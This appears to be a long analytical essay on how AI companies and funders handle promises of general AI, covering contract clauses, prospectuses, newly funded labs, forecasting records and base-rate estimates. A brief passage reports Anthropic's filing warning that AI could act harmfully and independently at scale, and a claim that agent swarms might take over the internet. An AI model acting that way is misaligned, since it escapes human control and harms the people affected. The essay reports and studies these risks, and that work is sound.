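At first, OpenAI's board would decide when general AI had arrived, using the definition in the company's charter. Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system, so Microsoft was helping to pay for something it might have no right to use. The columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped return and then parting ways with them.

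The two companies agreed on a financial test in 2023, which The Information reported in December 2024. General AI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive in total under their caps. The test is an absurd definition of intelligence, but it sensibly protects Microsoft, which would keep its access until OpenAI could afford to pay it in full.

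In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built general AI. The announcement did not name the experts or describe the evidence they would need. OpenAI had a good reason to declare early, because it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel agreed, according to the terms on OpenAI's website. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel agreed or in 2030, whichever came first.

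| Test | What it measures | Could pass without general AI if… | Could fail despite general AI if… |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board applies the charter | The directors' opinion | the directors want to end Microsoft's licence | OpenAI still needs Microsoft's money and computers |
| Ability to earn about $100 billion | Earning power | a narrow product sells extremely well | rivals build equally good systems and prices collapse |
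| Expert panel verifies OpenAI's declaration | Agreement among the chosen experts | the experts give too much weight to test scores | OpenAI never makes a declaration, or the experts cannot agree |

The profit test is the easiest to pass without building general AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. The panel seems a better test, but its members would have had to decide how much weight to give brilliant mathematics when a system fails at many ordinary jobs, and researchers still disagree about that.

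The 2025 agreement also gave Microsoft the right to pursue general AI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before general AI had been declared, its models would be subject to limits based on computing power. This measure is much simpler because engineers can count calculations without agreeing on what intelligence is, although the count does not measure what the finished model can do.

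In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the definition of general AI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention general AI, so Willison had to infer that the clause on it no longer applied. He is probably right, because a declaration would no longer affect the payments or the length of the licence.

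OpenAI and Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake and knew the models better than almost anyone, chose two calendar dates and a sum of money over any definition of general AI. Nobody ever had to apply any of the three tests. The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI wanted to sell all its products through other cloud providers and Microsoft wanted a predictable income.

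### Amazon's $35 billion

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion to be paid by the end of March and the other $35 billion later. The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* raised the possibility that the second payment depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving general AI.

Amazon's filings, which GeekWire examined, confirm that if OpenAI files to sell shares to the public, Amazon has a few weeks to buy the rest of the shares it committed to. A "Mandatory Funding Event" would also require payment, within five business days, but Amazon redacted the definition in the published document. Amazon can choose to pay earlier. If neither event happens by the end of 2028, its obligation ends.

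Altman seemed to deny that general AI was involved, telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But that doesn't rule out the reported possibility that a payment would start when OpenAI reached general AI, so the report remains unconfirmed. If it is true, OpenAI has another strong financial reason to declare success early.

OpenAI can meet the listing condition without building general AI if it finds enough buyers for its shares. So 70 per cent of Amazon's money may depend on what other investors think of OpenAI.

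### Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus is the document a company must give to potential buyers of its shares. American companies file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages described risks to investors. SpaceX's prospectus, from a few months earlier, had 38 pages on risks out of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's.

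Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models might develop too fast for its safety measures, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Amodei had been more specific in September, when he said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The passage Ortutay quotes from the filing describes a similar danger but gives no date.

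People who read the filing closely disagreed about how alarming it was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Both could be right, because many of the 93 pages cover ordinary worries such as losing staff or breaking regulations.

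It is hard to know how much these warnings reveal about what Anthropic's managers believe. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that they deserve more weight than the company's earlier talk of danger, which worked partly as advertising, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. But that liability also gives the company a reason to list every conceivable risk. A company that thought human extinction almost impossible might still add a sentence about it, because leaving it out could be expensive.

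In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that its AI does the research that produces better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic had told investors in 2023 that the leaders would soon pull away, and by 2026 it was also warning them that it might be left behind. The plan is the closest thing he picks out to a stated step towards general AI, but it is a condition for success rather than a promise.

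### SpaceX, xAI and Musk's dates

Musk merged his AI company xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, so SpaceX's prospectus covers both. SpaceX offered shares to small investors as well as large ones. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), for buyers in the European Union, covered up to 55,555,555 shares at no more than $162 each, or about $9 billion at most.

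The American filing, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), defines AI in its long glossary as technology that enables machines to "learn, comprehend reality, solve complex problems" and act with growing autonomy, but the glossary has no entry for general AI. The dates in the opening summary are for hardware. SpaceX expected its Starship rocket to begin carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and expected to start launching satellites that run AI "as early as 2028". It gave no date for Macrohard, a planned system that would operate an entire software company.

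SpaceX then warned that all its timelines might slip. In an earlier draft, quoted in The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), it conceded that computing in orbit relied on unproven technologies. Musk had been much more confident about these plans in public.

He had also been giving dates for superhuman AI while xAI was raising money:

- In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the following year, or within two years. The next month xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion.
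- In October 2025 he put the chance that xAI's next large model, Grok 5, would achieve general AI at 10 per cent and rising. The company was then raising money for a round that reached $20 billion in January.
- That January he said at Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest.

The longer deadline in Musk's first forecast passed in April 2026, and no machine was better than the best people at everything. But the forecast was about the whole field, so it was not strictly a promise that xAI would build such a machine. The estimate for Grok 5 did concern xAI, but it gave only a 10 per cent chance, so it can't be called a broken promise. The Davos forecast has a year left.

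The prospectus may contain a version of the same claim. SpaceX estimated that it could eventually compete for $26.5 trillion of spending on AI, including $22.7 trillion on business software. The business software figure is about a quarter of the annual output of the countries the estimate covers, which exclude China and Russia. Businesses would be unlikely to spend that much unless AI did a large part of the work that people do now. Anyone who accepts the estimate therefore also accepts something close to general AI, without being given a date or probability for it. In 2025, SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion.

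Other executives besides Musk also gave dates outside legal documents, and Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected several from early 2025. Amodei was "relatively confident" that within two or three years models would gradually become better than people at almost everything. Altman reportedly told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver general AI during his new term, which ends in January 2029. Both men's companies announced large funding rounds that March. Axios noted that a few years is convenient because it is soon enough to excite people but long enough for them to forget. That suspicion is fair, but these deadlines have not passed yet.

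### What the law punishes

American law helps explain why dates for general AI appear in interviews rather than prospectuses. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Judges often excuse a forecast in a prospectus anyway if it comes with specific warnings. A date for general AI would still invite a lawsuit, and a company that can sell its shares without giving a date has little reason to include one.

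Courts also dismiss most complaints about vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Nobody could sue successfully over the quotation that opens SpaceX's summary, in which Musk talks about waking up in the morning and thinking that "the future is going to be great". A lawsuit over Ineffable's hope of making first contact with superintelligence would probably fail too.

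False statements about the present carry much more legal risk than promises about the future, even for a private company. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million after telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases. According to the prosecutors, the app had automated practically none of them, and workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing the orders by hand.

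Investors could in principle have discovered this by watching a few orders go through. A founder who predicts general AI by 2030 is much safer from prosecution, because the government would have to prove that the founder did not believe the prediction.

### Laboratories funded before they had a product

Since 2024 investors have put billions of dollars into new research laboratories, many with nothing to sell. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites one count of more than 40 such companies with over $40 billion between them, and another of 29 with $23 billion. In one analysis, fewer than 35 per cent of the laboratories sold anything.

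| Laboratory | Sum raised | Stated goal | Public date for general AI | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion by April 2025, more reported since | A safe superintelligence, as its only product | None | No published research or product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, 2025 | Capable AI that people can understand and adapt | None | None at the start, then products and revenue |
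| Reflection AI | $2 billion, October 2025 | Superintelligence, beginning with software that writes code, and later open models | None, but it aimed to release a large model in early 2026 | A tool that answers questions about a company's code |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion, March 2026 | AI that understands the physical world | None | Its founder's earlier research at Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | "First contact with superintelligence" | None | Its founder's work on game-playing AI at DeepMind |
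| Recursive Superintelligence | At least $500 million, 2026 | AI that improves itself | None | Its founders' earlier research |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | AI that solves important problems in machine learning, science and engineering | None | Counts of automated experiments, and early results for a few companies |

Investors relied mainly on the founders' reputations. Ilya Sutskever, who started Safe Superintelligence, had been OpenAI's chief scientist. Yann LeCun of AMI Labs had led AI research at Meta, and David Silver of Ineffable had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Jeff Dean started Discovery Loop with three other well-known Google researchers, according to Reuters (2026). Investors had reason to respect these people, as the Rockefeller Foundation had reason to respect those it funded in 1955. But a good research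 record is much weaker evidence that someone can build general AI than that they can do research, because nobody has built general AI before.

Safe Superintelligence has given outsiders the least information. It had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. Rojas now puts the total at $8 billion and reports that the company has still published no research. The company has always said it would not sell anything before it had a safe superintelligence, so its silence does not break a promise. But investors who rely on public information have learned almost nothing about its progress in more than two years.

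Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, began this way and still built a business. It has since released Tinker, a service for adapting AI models, and its own model, Inkling. By September 2026 the company's sales were running at more than $100 million a year, according to a source Rojas cites. Investors can now judge it as a business, though sales of Tinker are weak evidence of progress toward general AI.

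Discovery Loop published more numbers than most new laboratories. Dean reported that its 43 people had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents try to improve the company's own models and equipment. He also wrote that they had at least ten times the productivity per person that they had seen elsewhere. The loop count includes every attempt, whether or not it led to an improvement, and like Cyc's count of assertions, it might be lower for a better system. The productivity claim depends on "various metrics" that Dean did not name. Both figures suggest that the company is busy, but the results it has begun to share with a few other companies may eventually be better evidence.

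### Do larger sums come with vaguer promises?

Webmind named mid-2002 as the date for human-level intelligence. In 2013, Goertzel asked Epstein for $80 million, with a goal for every year, and did not get the money. By contrast, the seven laboratories in the table have raised between about $11 billion and $16 billion without publicly naming a year for general AI.

The type of funder seems to explain the missing deadlines better than the size of the sums, which is probably not the cause. Japan spent about $400 million on the Fifth Generation project and DARPA committed $1 billion to Strategic Computing, and both programmes had schedules. Small sums have also come without dates. DeepMind got its first $2.3 million in 2010, and no known pitch for that money included a deadline. An official has to justify public spending to a legislature or a ministry, and a timetable helps. A shareholder can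 make money by selling to a more optimistic shareholder, and may even prefer a company that has no deadline to miss.

A founder's fame also matters. Goertzel needed a detailed plan to be taken seriously, while Dean received thousands of job applications within a day of announcing his company. If famous founders can raise more money while promising less, large sums and vague promises will appear together even though neither causes the other.

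How precisely a company states its goal does not depend on how much it raised either. Safe Superintelligence has raised the most of the seven and has one of the clearest goals, a single product that it either has or hasn't built. Discovery Loop raised much less, and its aim is so broad that almost any useful result would satisfy it. A goal can also be precise without involving general AI. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory with a couple of dozen people and no product, raised $1 billion in 2026 to train models with less data and keep chips busier. One founder told Bloomberg that a 10 per cent improvement in every chip's performance would be worth a great deal. An engineer could measure such an improvement directly.

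These comparisons cover only what the companies made public. Investors in a private round may have seen a schedule, and Amazon presumably knows what its "Mandatory Funding Event" is. The public payment terms include exact time limits, such as five business days, the end of 2028, a revenue share until 2030 and a licence until 2032, but they are not exact about general AI.

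## Counts of dated AI predictions and of the cases here

Most of the laboratories funded since 2024 have not given a year for general AI, but other people have published dates since the 1950s, and researchers have collected and counted them.

### The 95 predictions

The best-known count is in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 said when machines would be as capable as people. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a predictor gave a 50 per cent chance. He counted a survey of many experts as one prediction, the median expert's.

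The method involved a lot of judgement. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that later edited the data, pointed out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean about the same thing, but that the midpoint rule could put them 50 years apart.

The predictions often differed by 50 years or so. But 34 of the 95 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala took this as weak evidence for the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. A date that far off makes the work sound relevant, and the predictor will probably have retired before anyone can check it. They found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

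Nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, so the joke is true of about a third of them at best. Most were also fairly new in 2012, too recent to have been proved wrong. The median date in Armstrong and Sotala's version was 2030, which is still more than three years away.

### Experts and everyone else

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts'. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding was a mistake. The spreadsheet had a column for how each person had arrived at a date but none for whether that person was an expert, and the paper had apparently treated everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared in both the expert and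 non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictors' fields:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

In AI Impacts' version, predictions made since 2000 had a median date of 2033 among people working on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers. The groups seem to differ, though they are small.

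Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offered several explanations for the 18-year gap. People working on general AI may be too hopeful about their own projects, as planners usually are. They may know something that others don't. Or people who think general AI is close may be the ones who choose to work on it. She found that the data fitted all of these about equally well. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* put more weight on the last explanation, and suggested that this selection made published predictions too early by something like decades.

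The decision to publish probably adds to the bias. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest may not, so someone collecting predictions from these books could find only early dates. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later.

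All this seemed a good reason to discount the optimists, but they may turn out to be right. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI was about 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which is exactly the median date that the supposedly biased researchers had given. (The Metaculus date had moved two years later over the previous year, and its definition requires some skill at robotics.)

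### How much early hype there was

The early optimism was real. The six earliest predictions in AI Impacts' data all expected a wait shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6 per cent

of the time. But those six came from people who had chosen to write down a date. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, that later writers often exaggerated it, and that plenty of well-informed people never shared it.

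At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, to be more hopeful. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, the largest group, 42 per cent, expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years, which now looks like a good forecast.

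Muehlhauser also found the collection too narrow to support strong conclusions, because many of the forecasts came from a few circles of people. Alexander Kruel's interviews supplied 23 of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted. Most of those interviews appeared on a website created by the institute that had commissioned the search.

The collection has especially few predictions from the years that matter most to a study of funders. Muehlhauser counted only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power. In those years Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation, DARPA funded Strategic Computing and MCC funded Cyc, and all three projects had schedules. Published predictions therefore greatly understate how many promises were made in the period.

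Muehlhauser tried to guess how he would have done as an adviser at the time. He thought that with fewer than 15 hours of study, and mostly optimists to talk to, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have agreed with Shannon. He knew how things had turned out, so he may have overestimated his judgment, but a week's work would have cost little for an agency about to spend millions.

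### Forecasts that now look too late

Since 2022 the most common error in predictions about AI has been to expect too little. That year 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) answered questions about the future. Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 questions that had been settled. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups had been too hopeful about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

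The gap then widened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try because insight is so hard to predict.

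Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd had reason to welcome this result, because he had argued in early 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030. But he also reports bad misses of his own, including the 7 per cent chance he gave AI of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

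The pessimism arose partly because forecasters underestimated how fast methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reviews two forecasts based on the computing power that general AI might need. The forecasters came close on spending and the price of computing, but algorithms improved by 200 per cent a year, far faster than they had assumed.

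These results cover exams, revenue and particular feats, and they don't settle when general AI will arrive. Informed people still disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for when most of the panel would agree that general AI exists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median forecast of 2047 from 2,778 researchers, 13 years earlier than the result of a survey only a year before. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Funders therefore can't safely rely on such forecasts to be accurate to within a decade.

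### Forecasts and promises made for money

These forecasts were all about the whole field. A project that promises general AI to a funder has a harder task because it must build the machine itself. Suppose general AI has an even chance of arriving by 2030, and ten equally good laboratories are trying to build it first. Each then has a 5 per cent chance of building it first by that date. Even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, at least nine of the ten laboratories would disappoint any funder who had paid for them to be first. A project can also fail for reasons unrelated to the science, as Webmind did when it ran out of cash.

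Asking for money may make people more optimistic. Patrick Winston of MIT thought it did. Muehlhauser quotes him telling *Fortune* in 1982 that researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money for AI was scarce. A proper test would compare people's predictions while they were raising money with the same people's predictions at other times. Armstrong and Sotala, AI Impacts and Muehlhauser did not make that comparison. The closest evidence is the 18-year gap between researchers on general AI and their colleagues, but Grace's other explanations could account for it. The company leaders in Todd's study were raising billions and were more hopeful than anyone else, but they had also seen models that the public had not.

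Surviving documents from funded projects give some evidence against Winston's view. Minsky's 1970 proposal to ARPA was much more cautious than his 1967 book, and SpaceX's prospectus was more cautious than Musk's interviews. People may exaggerate least when they write to a funder, because the funder can keep the document. We don't know what they said in private conversation.

### The funded projects

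The table lists the main projects since 1955 that asked for money to build general AI or something close to it. Only dated promises whose deadline has passed count towards the base rate, and each project counts once, however many dates it missed.

| Project | What it promised | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1955 | A significant advance on at least one problem, such as language | Summer 1956 | **Counts, not kept** |
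| Perceptron, 1958 | A machine that reads and writes | About 1959 | **Counts, not kept** |
| Stanford, 1963 | A robot that assembles an electronic kit | About 1965 | **Counts, not kept** |
| MIT, 1970 | Better vision and language programs | None | No date |
| ARPA speech programme, 1971 | Understanding of 1,000 spoken words | 1976 | Narrow AI, result disputed |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Computers that converse and translate | 1992 | **Counts, not kept** |
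| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Three military applications | 1993 | Narrow AI, mostly not kept |
| Cyc, 1985 | An encyclopaedia in a form computers can use, then learning by reading | 1993, then 1995 | **Counts, not kept** |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | AI that passes human intelligence | 2020 at the latest | **Counts, not kept** |
| Webmind, 2001 | A program with human-level intelligence | Mid-2002 | **Counts, not kept** |
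| Novamente, 2006 | Human-level AI | 2014 | Depended on funding that never came |
| Human Brain Project, 2010 | Progress towards simulating a brain | None in the proposal | No date |
| DeepMind, 2010 | General AI | None in any known pitch | No date |
| OpenAI, 2015 and 2019 | General AI | None | No date |
| SingularityNET, 2017 | A marketplace for AI, and general AI eventually | None | No date |
| Beijing Institute, 2020 | General AI | None known | No date |
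| Adaptive AI, Vicarious, GoodAI, Adept and Keen, 2001 to 2022 | General AI | None | No date |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model ten times as capable as the best of the day | About October 2024 | Impossible to score |
| xAI, 2025 | A 10 per cent chance of general AI from its next model | None | A probability, not a promise |
| Seven laboratories funded since 2024 | Various, including superintelligence | None | No date |

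Only seven promises qualify for the count, and none was kept. Some are doubtful cases. The perceptron's date comes from a newspaper, Stanford's from McCarthy's memory, and Webmind's from the notice that announced its collapse. The Singularity Institute called its dates a best guess. A generous judge might count Dartmouth's promise as kept, since ideas from that summer led to useful programs within three years, but McCarthy himself thought the group made much less progress than he had expected.

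Only Webmind and the Singularity Institute gave a date for general AI itself, while the other five promised steps toward it. So in seventy years, very few people have given a funder a date for general AI that anyone can now check.

### The base rate

None kept out of seven gives a base rate of zero, but seven failures can't show that the eighth project is certain to fail. Statisticians have several ways to deal with this. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary cases to the record, one promise kept and one broken. If k promises out of n were kept, the estimate for the next one is

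(k + 1) / (n + 2) = (0 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 1/9 ≈ 11 per cent.

A method named after Harold Jeffreys adds only half a case of each kind:

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1) = 0.5 / 8 ≈ 6 per cent.

It is also possible to ask how high the true rate, p, could be before seven failures in a row became a surprise. If a surprise means something that happens less than 5 per cent of the time, the limit is the value at which

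(1 − p)⁷ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 35 per cent.

The record is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from zero to about one in three. Twelve failures out of twelve would have lowered Laplace's estimate to 7 per cent, Jeffreys's to 4 per cent and the upper limit to 22 per cent. Laplace's estimate would still have been nearly twice Jeffreys's, though both are calculated from the same facts.

The calculation also assumes that the seven cases are independent, but they aren't. McCarthy led both the Dartmouth and the Stanford projects. American companies set up MCC, which paid for Cyc, because they feared the Fifth Generation, and Cyc and the Fifth Generation both relied on people to write down rules. If the seven cases count as only three independent ones, the upper limit rises to 63 per cent.

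The cases are also famous ones, and missed dates tend to be remembered. A laboratory that met a modest target in 1965 would be hard to find today, so the true success rate for steps is probably higher than the list suggests. Counting failed companies that left no records would lower the rate.

Promises of general AI itself have a further problem, because the first success would largely end the series. If 19 projects failed and the twentieth succeeded, Laplace's rule would have put the twentieth's chance of success at 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The estimate falls with every failure, so it is lowest just before the first success.

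### Choosing the reference class

The answer also depends on which projects seem comparable.

| Reference class | Kept | Laplace | Jeffreys | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0 of 7 | 11% | 6% | 35% |
| Steps towards general AI | 0 of 5 | 14% | 8% | 45% |
| General AI itself | 0 of 2 | 25% | 17% | 78% |
| Well-funded projects | 0 of 3 | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| Promises made since 2010 | 0 of 0 | 50% | 50% | None |
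| All seven plus five borderline cases | 2 of 12 | 21% | 19% | 44% |

The well-funded projects are the Fifth Generation, Cyc and Webmind (which had 130 staff). They seem to do better than the full list only because there are fewer of them. The estimate includes imaginary cases, which count for more when there are few real ones. This also leads to the absurd result that general AI is easier to deliver than a step towards it.

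A funder would most like to use the class of projects since 2010, but it is empty because none of them made a public promise with both a date and a usable test. The 50 per cent figure for this class is just the assumption that the formulas start from.

The last row shows how much the estimates depend on the counting rules. It adds Strategic Computing, Novamente and the Human Brain Project as failures, taking Markram's ten years as the deadline for the last. It also adds the ARPA speech programme as a success, on the view that HARPY met its target, and Anthropic as another, on the view that what mattered was a training run of the promised size. These choices are debatable but not unreasonable, and they roughly double Laplace's estimate and triple Jeffreys's. Adding the Human Brain Project alone would hardly change the result, since no successes in eight cases gives 10 per cent by Laplace's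 rule.

### Whether to ignore the old record

There is a good case for leaving the old projects out of the count altogether. In 1961 Minsky would not rule out that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a phone sold in 2015 was about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. The early projects had far too little computing power, and most of them depended on rules written by hand. Several of the steps they failed to deliver, such as reading, conversation and translation, are now ordinary products. A company that starts with this technology is hardly repeating Cyc's attempt, so a formula that assumes a constant chance of success doesn't fit.

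The reply is that the record reflects the people making the promises as much as the machines. The founders of earlier projects also had new methods and working programs, and could have explained why previous failures did not apply to them. Lenat's staff entered their million facts roughly on time but were wrong about what would happen next. Todd's results suggest that this overoptimism continues in a milder form, since the companies' leaders tended to name dates a little too early even in a period when AI surprised almost everyone.

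The record is more useful for judging when general AI might arrive than whether it can be built. A perceptron's inability to read in 1959 is a poor reason to give a leading laboratory an 11 per cent chance of success in 2026. But if the delays that Todd found also applied to longer forecasts, which nobody has yet been able to test, a promise of general AI in two years would mean a wait of two to six years.

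## Studies of how well funders predict results

A base rate is the same for every project in its class, so a funder still has to judge whether a particular project is better than the rest. No study has tested how well funders judge pitches for general AI specifically. The closest evidence comes from medical grants, energy research and start-ups, where enough projects have finished for researchers to compare early judgements with results.

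### Medical grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to score grant applications. It turns the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best, and usually funds applications in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the percentiles of 137,215 grants from 1980 to 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed.

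Among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions, a score about ten points worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations and 22 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 per cent. The reviewers apparently noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If an official took one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, and guessed that the one with the better score was cited more, the guess would be right about 54 per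 cent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations at all.

Both results can be true, because an average difference can be large while single grants remain unpredictable. Fang and colleagues found 9.6 fewer citations for each point of score, so a gap of ten points comes to

10 × 9.6 = 96 citations,

or about a third of the 291 that the average grant in Li and Agha's data received. But the standard deviation, a measure of how widely grants differed, was 574 citations. An agency that makes thousands of grants will do noticeably better by following the scores. An official who has to choose between two good proposals learns almost nothing from them, and someone choosing among a few AI laboratories is in much the same position.

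*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) describes an experiment at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in which simulated NIH panels had the same difficulty. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick the best fifth of applications and that the agency then choose among those by lottery or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for some of its grants.

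### The applications that nobody funded

Both analyses cover only applications that the NIH funded, which in 2013 were just 14 per cent of the total. Li and Agha deliberately left out rejected applications. Grant money helps scientists publish, so comparing the two groups would have mixed up the quality of the proposals with the effect of the money. The data therefore can't show how many good projects the panels turned away.

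Leaving out rejected proposals can also make review panels look worse at predicting results than they are. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most points, because teams have already turned away nearly everyone short. Similarly, a panel may be very good at spotting hopeless proposals and still rank those it funds almost at random.

The record of general AI has the same gap, because all seven dated promises that count towards the base rate were funded.

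### Whether reviewers mark down new ideas

Panels might reject good projects for being unusual. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They sent each of 142 researchers 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, and hid reviewers' and applicants' names from each other. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. Reviewers also gave lower scores to work close to their own field, by as much as 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

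The result about closeness is stronger than the one about novelty, because Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned experts to proposals but could not randomly assign novelty. They concede that very novel projects may be worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

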